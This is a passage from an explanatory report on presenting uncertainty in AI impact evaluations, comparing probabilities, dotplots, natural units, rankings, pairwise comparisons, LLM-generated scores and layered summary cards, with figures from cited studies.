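The closest experimental evidence comes from weather research. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) gave people a virtual budget and asked them to decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a frost cost more. Kay and colleagues report that people made better decisions when the temperature forecast included a probability, and that they did better even than people who were told which choice was best on average. Kay and colleagues explain that good advice sometimes leads to precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and people who see a few of these may stop following it. Someone who salted the roads because of a 30 percent chance of frost expects most such nights to stay above freezing.

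In the loan experiment, by contrast, a well-placed class beat the full score. One possible reason is that the people salting roads knew the probability of the event itself and could weigh it against the costs, while the loan specialists had an AI's score and first had to work out how much to trust it. LeClerc's own experiments also favoured giving people uncertainty estimates, although the best way to express them varied with the situation.

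Even with a clear probability, a panel may take too much risk. LeClerc points out that people tend to gamble when they must choose between a certain loss and a possible one. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants imagined a disease that threatened 600 people. They chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. The expected number of deaths was the same, but 78 percent chose the gamble. The cost of an audit is certain, so a panel may be tempted to leave D alone because its impact is "probably" below 67. Agreeing on the 25 percent rule before seeing the results would make that harder.

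A single exceedance probability can compress the scale as badly as classes do. A, B and C all have almost no chance of exceeding 67, and a system that scores 80 would be almost as certain as F to exceed it. Adding thresholds solves this. At a threshold of 33, B has a 34 percent chance and C has a 66 percent chance. At 90, F has a 92 percent chance and E has almost none.

### Quantile dotplots

Kay and colleagues invented the quantile dotplot to show when a bus might arrive. To draw one with 20 dots, an evaluator divides the distribution of possible true values into 20 equally likely parts and plots a dot at the middle value of each, stacking dots that fall close together. Each dot stands for a 5 percent chance. This table is a rough version for D and E, turned on its side.

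| True impact | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 55 | ● | |
| 55 to 59 | ●● | |
| 59 to 63 | ●●●●● | ●● |
| 63 to 67 | ●●●●●●● | ●●●●● |
| 67 to 71 | ●●● | ●●●●●● |
| 71 to 75 | ●● | ●●●●● |
| 75 to 79 | | ●● |

A panel can count five of D's dots above 67, which gives a 25 percent chance, close to the exact 27 percent. It can do the same for any other threshold without asking the evaluator for a new calculation. Without dots, it would have to judge the area under a curve. *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a post on a statistics blog, explains that people do this less accurately than they count. Counts also seem to help specialists. Kay and colleagues cite research in which more medical experts correctly interpreted a positive test result when they saw numbers of cases.

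To test the display, Kay and colleagues asked 541 people, most of them users of a bus app, to estimate probabilities from four kinds of chart. When the true chance was 50 percent, estimates from a 20-dot chart had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for a smooth curve. With 100 dots, people did no better than with the curve, probably because they stopped counting. Most people can tell at a glance how many objects there are, up to about five, and the stacks in a 20-dot chart are rarely taller than that.

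People were also more confident with 20 dots, and this was the only chart for which greater confidence went with greater accuracy. But they rated its attractiveness at 43 out of 100, compared with 66 for the curve. A few did not want to see any uncertainty, and five feared having to take responsibility for a wrong decision instead of blaming the app. Some panel members may like classes for that reason.

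Better estimates do not guarantee better decisions, so Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions directly, paying 408 people according to when they chose to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for every minute at home and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute they waited for the bus. Each participant made up to 40 decisions and learned the outcome of each. By the end, people who saw a 50-dot chart made choices worth 97 percent of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent. A 20-dot chart and a cumulative curve, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did almost as well.

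The interval chart did worse than dotplots. Fernandes and colleagues also tested a sentence that gave the time after which the bus had a 60, 85 or 99 percent chance of arriving. At 60 or 99 percent, people eventually decided nearly as well as with the best charts, but at 85 percent they learned little and did about as well as people with no information about uncertainty. Whether a single probability statement helps can therefore depend on the level the evaluator chooses, while a dotplot leaves that choice to the reader.

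Much of the improvement came with practice. Decisions with the best charts improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment, as participants saw whether they had caught the bus. An impact panel seldom gets such quick feedback, so the chart alone is unlikely to help it as much. The panel could practise on past cases with known outcomes.

Separate dotplots also do not directly show the probability that D is really worse than E, which is 24 percent if their errors are independent. An animated chart can show this by drawing one possible pair of true values in each frame, so D is above E in about a quarter of the frames.

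### Natural units

The formats so far require the reader to know what a point on the scale means. Natural units, such as people affected, deaths or dollars, remove that requirement. Suppose a score of 60 stands for 10,000 people seriously affected each year and every 20 points multiplies the number by ten. D then affects about 16,000 people, E 28,000 and F 710,000, so F's impact is 25 times E's. If each point instead stood for 1,000 people, F's impact would be only 1.4 times E's. A panel that sees only the scores 69 and 97 can't tell which conversion applies.

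Converting to natural units can also make the interval asymmetric. With the first conversion, D's interval from 54 to 74 becomes about 5,000 to 49,000 people. The upper end is much further from 16,000 than the lower end is, which matters to a panel that has to plan for bad outcomes.

The bus experiments used minutes, so participants didn't have to work out what a step on the scale meant. We don't know how much this helped, because no group saw an abstract score. Many social impacts have no such unit, and those that do may not share the same one. A panel given estimates of deaths for one system and lost privacy for another still has to decide how to compare them.

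### How 272 experts gave probabilities for AI harms

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study combined natural units with threshold probabilities. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Substantial" harm, for example, meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm went up to 1 million deaths or $10 billion. The experts did this twice, once without pragmatic precautions and once with them. In later rounds they saw histograms of everyone's answers.

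Saeri and colleagues chose this method because asking for a single level would have hidden the experts' uncertainty. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on "substantial", and another puts 60 there, 20 on "negligible" and 20 on "catastrophic". Both would choose "substantial" if they had to pick one level, and both have an average severity of 3, even though the second sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the first sees none.

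The researchers averaged the distributions and drew a curve for each risk, one above another, so readers can compare whole distributions as well as averages. They also reported each risk's chance of catastrophe, with 95 percent intervals. That chance is an exceedance probability, with the threshold set in deaths, dollars or an equivalent harm.

The probabilities show an effect of precautions that classes would hide. Precautions lowered the average severity of each risk by about half a point or less. The five most severe risks started just below 3.5 and would round to "substantial" with or without precautions. But the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, and the chance from competition between AI developers or states fell from 16.6 to 7 percent.

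After a pilot with six experts, the researchers raised the severity scale's lower limit for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the upper limit for severe losses at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The researchers also doubt that the harms within each level are equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million deaths, which is in the same level.

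The intervals around the averages, such as 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities, show how much the averages might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. They do not account for any mistake that most of the experts share. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, although they found that the panel's estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

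A simpler survey display also keeps the numbers. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 118 AI experts and 400 US voters about 18 risks. They plotted each risk as a point on a chart of likelihood against impact, with 95 percent intervals in both directions. The chart looks like a risk matrix, but two risks in the same corner stay separate. Readers can also see whether two groups disagree about a risk's likelihood or its impact. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that disagreement about likelihood calls for more work on causes, and disagreement about impact calls for more work on effects.

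### When the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty

The most serious objection to all these formats is that they can look more complete than they are. D's interval from 54 to 74 covers only the error that repeating the evaluation would reveal. If the scale measures social impact poorly, D's true impact could easily be outside that range.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses tests in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. For each test, it divides the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher, so 1 means equal treatment. The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95 percent interval from 0.759 to 0.768. This narrow interval describes the uncertainty in the average, while the ratios in individual tests ranged from 0.042 to 1.

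By a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, and 55 percent of the tests fell below this threshold. Wilson and colleagues then used 0.666 instead, because a split of 20 to 30 is the smallest statistically significant gap among 50 selected candidates. Only 21 percent of the tests fell below 0.666. Each percentage had a sampling error of about 1 point either way, but changing the threshold moved the result by about 34 points.

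Suppose a similar error in the running example shifts every system's score up or down by the same amount, typically 10 points. The standard error of each score rises to √(5² + 10²), or about 11. D's interval widens to between 42 and 86, and its chance of exceeding 67 rises from 27 to 39 percent, while E's falls from 66 to 57 percent. The objection is therefore right that the original probabilities were too confident.

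But this error cancels out when the panel compares two systems, so F is still almost certainly worse than E. Comparisons become unreliable when the scale is biased for or against particular systems. For example, a questionnaire that gives too many points for handling sensitive data would overrate medical systems and underrate others, and repeating it would not reveal the problem.

Classes don't avoid this problem. An evaluator who calls E "high" is using the same faulty scale, and the label doesn't show that E's chance of being above the cut point has fallen to 57 percent. A wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, but readers may not notice the extra width. They are less likely to overlook a result shown under two defensible thresholds, which is how Wilson and colleagues presented theirs.

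Many evaluations do not even report sampling error. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of results on the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that 21 gave single figures with no measure of how much they might vary.

### Judging the strength of the knowledge

Risk science, which studies how to assess and communicate risks, has a method for uncertainty that nobody can calculate. The evaluator gives a probability and rates the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak, based on how much data there is, how bold the assumptions are and whether experts agree. Kerr and colleagues similarly distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence.

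The evaluator can also give a range of probabilities. Wilson and colleagues put the chance of discrimination in their example between about 20 and 57 percent, a range that covers both thresholds and their sampling errors. They called the knowledge weak, partly because the tests left out human reviewers and used simplified CVs. For D, an evaluator might report "a 27 to 39 percent chance of exceeding 67; weak knowledge, because nobody has checked the scale against actual harm".

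This judgment helps a panel decide whether to wait. If the knowledge behind D's probability is weak, a study of the scale might move it well away from the panel's 25 percent rule. If the knowledge is strong, further research will probably change little, and the panel may as well decide now. Even a careful evaluation can rest on weak knowledge if the data are poor.

Wilson and colleagues combine these elements in an AI Risk Report Card. It describes the activity and the possible harm, then the severity, the random variation and the gaps in knowledge, and ends with an overall risk level. Their hiring example is rated "moderate harm likely", "minimal variability" and "high uncertainty", which together give "very high risk". The card therefore summarises its results as classes and combines them into another class, much as a risk matrix does. But the main figures appear under the headings, so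 a panel can ignore the overall label. Wilson and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether the card is useful.

Rating the strength of knowledge as "strong", "moderate" or "weak" also uses classes, and two evaluators may disagree about which one applies. But these classes don't replace a more informative number, because there is usually no cardinal score for the strength of knowledge. They may make a panel trust the result less, as the vague statements did in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, which is reasonable if nobody has checked the scale.

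## Alternatives that change the task: rankings, comparisons and layered reports

A panel choosing which AI systems to examine first may only need to know which are more harmful than others. An evaluator can provide this with a ranking, without scores or classes.

### What a ranking leaves out

Ranked from highest impact to lowest, the six systems are F, E, D, C, B and A. The panel can now order all 15 pairs, including the three that tied under the classes. But the ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are. E is one place above D and D is one place above C, although E scores 5 points more than D and D scores 29 more than C. The ranking also doesn't show whether any system has a high impact, because six nearly harmless systems with scores from 1 to 6 would produce the same kind of list.

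A ranking needs its own statement of uncertainty, because some positions are much more certain than others. The table shows the chance that each pair of neighbours is in the right order when each score has the same standard error of 5.

| Neighbours | Gap in points | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| F above E | 28 | almost 100% |
| E above D | 5 | 76% |
| D above C | 29 | almost 100% |
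| C above B | 4 | 71% |
| B above A | 19 | over 99% |

The whole ranking has about a 54 percent chance of being right, compared with 20 percent for getting all six class labels right. But a bare list doesn't show the panel that E and D might be in the wrong order.

An evaluator can fix this by giving ranges of places. F is first, E and D are second or third, C and B are fourth or fifth, and A is sixth. Unlike the three classes, these ranges group systems only when their scores are too close to rank. On a longer list, the groups may overlap. If four systems score 40, 46, 52 and 58, neighbouring scores differ by no more than one standard error of the difference, but the lowest and highest differ by more than two and a half. No grouping describes these systems well, so each needs its own range of places.

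The longer the list, the more information a ranking can carry compared with class labels. Six systems can be ranked in 720 ways, so a ranking can carry log₂ 720, or 9.5 bits, about the same as six labels from three equally common classes. For 24 risks, a ranking can carry 79 bits, compared with 38 for the labels.

Combining several panel members' rankings by majority may not give a consistent order. Suppose one member ranks three systems D, E, C, another ranks them E, C, D, and a third ranks them C, D, E. Two of the three put D above E, two put E above C, and two put C above D, so each system is ranked below another by a majority. Averaging the members' scores always gives an order, though it may contain ties.

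### Asking people to compare

Evaluators can also collect comparisons instead of scores, by showing people two systems at a time and asking which has the greater impact. With enough answers, they can estimate how far apart the systems are. In a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each item has a true value, and a person comparing two items perceives the difference between their values plus a random error. If 76 percent of judges rank system E above system D, the model places E about 0.7 standard deviations of that error above D. If 98 percent do, the gap is about 2.1 standard deviations.

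Comparisons still cannot establish the absolute level of any system's impact, because adding 50 points to every system's true value would leave every comparison unchanged. Someone has to rate at least one system against an outside standard before the panel can judge whether any system's impact is high.

Shah and colleagues, whose city-distance experiment came up earlier, ran seven such experiments with 100 online workers in each. They randomly assigned each worker to the scoring or comparison version. To compare the two versions, they ordered each worker's scores by comparing answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

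| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, scores turned into an order | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
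| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons produced fewer errors in every task, although the margin for taglines was only 2 points. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" for those tasks means disagreement between workers. Comparisons were also faster, perhaps partly because one answer covers two items.

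The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because these comparisons were not computed from scores. Differences between strict and lenient workers cannot explain the gap, because Shah and colleagues only compared scores given by the same worker. An evaluator who has not yet asked the experts for scores may therefore do better to ask for comparisons.

Comparisons may not improve the final estimate even when they produce fewer errors per answer, because each one gives only the direction of a difference. Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks by combining the answers of five randomly chosen workers, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons cut the average squared error for city distances from 0.330 to 0.168 and reduced it slightly for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, scores did as well as comparisons or slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). The researchers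 advise trying both methods on a few cases with known answers, but an impact panel may struggle to find such cases.

The number of pairs also grows quickly, to 276 for 24 systems. A panel can skip most pairs if it chooses the remaining ones well. Suppose health specialists compare only medical systems, finance specialists compare only financial ones, and a single pair links the two groups. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the total error then grows with the cube of the number of systems. It grows only with the square if each system is compared with a few others from across the whole list. Even so, an expert needs far longer to compare two AI evaluations than to compare two circles.

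### Language models that rank better than they score

A language model's evaluation scores can be badly wrong while their order is still useful. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the UK's Research Excellence Framework, in which expert panels grade university research from one star to four. Universities submit five-page case studies on how their research has benefited society, so grading these case studies is close to evaluating social impact.

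In *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*, Kousha and Thelwall (2024) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score 6,220 of these case studies. When the model read the full text, it gave 99 percent of them the top score five times out of five. Its average score was 3.996, compared with 3.24 for the experts. If an evaluator divided the scale into three equal classes, practically every case study would be "high".

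The model did better when given only the title and summary and told to be very strict. Its scores then correlated with the experts' in all 34 fields, from 0.18 in economics to 0.56 in psychology. For department averages, the correlation reached 0.71 in sport science. The true agreement on single case studies may be higher, because the funding bodies had destroyed the individual scores and the researchers had to use each department's average. However, the model did best without the details of the impact, so Kousha and Thelwall conclude that its scores were intelligent guesses rather than full assessments.

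The order was clearer in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025), which covers 1,872 statements about departments' staff, funding and facilities. The same model's rank correlation with the experts was above 0.6 in 27 of 34 fields, although its average score was above 3.65 in every field, much higher than the experts'. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd conclude that the individual scores are inaccurate and that the order of the departments is the useful result. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.7 is informative, but the model still reverses the experts' order for about one pair of departments in four.

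Scoring every department too generously by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but giving many of them the top score does, because they become tied. In clinical medicine, the model gave the top score to 23 of 31 departments, while the experts gave it to 4. This tied more than half of all pairs in the model's ranking, and Kousha and colleagues found no significant rank correlation between the model's scores and the experts'. A newer model, GPT-5.1, did no better in this field.

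Better instructions can correct the overall level of a model's ratings without improving the order in which it ranks papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared model ratings of 7,083 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with each paper's average rating from three to five human reviews. The table shows how one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated the papers on a scale of 1 to 10 under four of the ten sets of instructions.

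| Instructions | Average excess over human ratings | Mean error per paper | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review form only | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| Standard review | 1.33 | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Added guidance to be selective | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Added past scores and a rule to lower the rating | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The instructions that brought the model's average closest to the human ratings also produced the worst ranking of the papers. Showing that a model's average matches the experts' therefore doesn't show how well it ranks papers or how far off it is on any one paper. Qin and colleagues argue that each of these needs separate evidence.

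A model's ranking can also be biased. Relative to human reviewers, all four models that Qin and colleagues tested rated the third of papers with the longest titles 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the third with the shortest, after adjustment for other features of the papers. This is only an association, but a model that favours long titles would rank some papers higher for a poor reason.

Showing only the ranking makes sense when a check against experts has found that the model ranks systems well but scores them too high or too low, and when the panel is choosing among systems of the same kind. Kousha and Thelwall warn against using model scores like theirs in mixed groups. In their study, the model gave clinical medicine an average score of 3.98 and the performing arts 3.35. A ranking that mixes medical and artistic AI systems could have the same problem. The evaluator should also report how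 often the ranking agreed with the experts', because a rank such as "third of 24" otherwise looks exact.

A panel cannot decide from a ranking alone whether any system needs safeguards. The evaluator first has to correct the overall level of the scores, for example by having experts score a sample and rescaling the model's scores to match. Even this may not be enough for every kind of system. When Qin and colleagues rescaled four models' ratings of papers to match the reviewers' overall average and spread, all four models still rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points too low.

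Classes with fixed cut points suit these scores particularly badly because they depend on the scores' absolute levels, which the model gets wrong, and discard much of the ranking, which is partly right.

### Reports in layers

An evaluator can combine formats in a layered report, which gives a short summary first, then the scores, then the methods and uncertainty behind them. For D, the summary might read "64 out of 100, too close to E to separate". The next layer would give D's interval and its chance of exceeding 67, and the last would explain how the evaluators built the scale. A class in the summary does less harm than a class reported alone, but only for panel members who read past the summary, where they can check how close D came to "high".

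The best experimental evidence on short summaries comes from Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*. Their card lists an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and models, and has a code that links to a full report. They tested it with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population in age, sex and race.

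Each participant used the card for one system and a full report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. After reading, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words that supported or opposed the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Average time, report | Average time, card | Usability out of 100, report | Usability out of 100, card |
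|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 59 | 67 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58 | 69 |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 49 | 63 |

The card improved the emails by more than a point in every group and saved time. The specialists' emails improved at least as much as the public's, which matters for expert panels because experts might be expected to need the full report. 70 percent of the public and 58 percent of each specialist group preferred the card for the task. Some of those who did not found it too simple for a complex decision.

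But a better email does not necessarily reflect a better decision, because participants could support or oppose either system and neither answer counted as wrong. The top rating went to emails with a clear recommendation and varied arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card uses much the same headings, so people who used it could cover those topics more easily. The raters had also helped design the card, although they did not know which emails came from people who used it.

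The experiment does not show whether a summary should contain a class, because every card shown to participants had one, a coloured bar with the system's risk level under the EU AI Act. It also did not test whether people make better use of a report when they start from a summary, because it compared the card and the report as alternatives. Bogucka and colleagues suggest combining the two in future work, and say that cards cannot replace detailed reports where a company has to prove that it complies with the law.

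### Evaluation Cards and the ImpactBench label

Two projects from 2026 apply layers to AI evaluations, though with less evidence about readers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. The site opens in a summary mode, which states in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Readers can switch to a research mode for the technical details of the same results. For example, where the summary says that nobody documented how a model was prompted, the research mode lists the missing settings.

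Readers of the site can trace a broad claim, such as a high score in mathematics, down to the test, subset and scoring rule behind it. This keeps the detail that a class would discard, but because the site gives no letter grades and sets no pass marks, a panel has to decide for itself what counts as high.

The design draws on interviews with 12 people who evaluate AI or use the results. All the policy specialists among them said policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details. Reactions to the site were mostly positive, and one interviewee called the time it saved "huge". But the researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and did not measure time saved or effects on decisions. The interviews show that busy readers want a summary, but systematic usability tests are still to come, and there is no evidence yet that this summary helps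 readers decide.

The site has shown that there is often little to put in the lower layers. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the site's 5 percent threshold about half the time. One reported that the model Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 percent on a knowledge test, and another reported 61.8 percent.

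Some of these conflicts may be errors in how the site matches names, since a check found that it matched them correctly for only 77 percent of benchmarks. But if even part of the gap is real, it is far larger than the standard errors that evaluators usually report. A panel shown only "low" or only "intermediate" for this model would not know that another organisation's figure could have put it in the other class.

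*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, proposes a short standard summary of a model's test results, including the languages and safety tests covered. It recommends usability studies with the intended readers to guide the summary's design. Its sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a Chinese model, has no safety results. An empty row at least makes that gap visible, which an overall class would not.

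In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) propose an "AI nutrition label" for a model's effects on its users. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, and another language model judged whether the model in each conversation showed a particular helpful behaviour or avoided a particular harm. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7 percent of the evaluations and avoided the harms in 53.1 percent. The label would summarise such results and link to the 809 underlying measures and the conversations.

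The argument for the label is an analogy with food packaging, where a standard summary helps shoppers who know little about nutrition. The checks Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe test the scores. For example, the majority view of human experts matched the automated judge in 83.3 percent of the cases the experts reviewed. This agreement supports the scores, but it isn't evidence that a label helps people choose a model.

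The ImpactBench website also ranks the models, which brings back the problem of D and E. Each model had 4,854 conversations, six for each of 809 measures. If the six tend to turn out alike, the result is only about as precise as one from 809 independent conversations, and a success rate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A gap of 2 points between two models could then easily be chance. Unless the ranking shows this, a panel member has to open the lower layers to see it.
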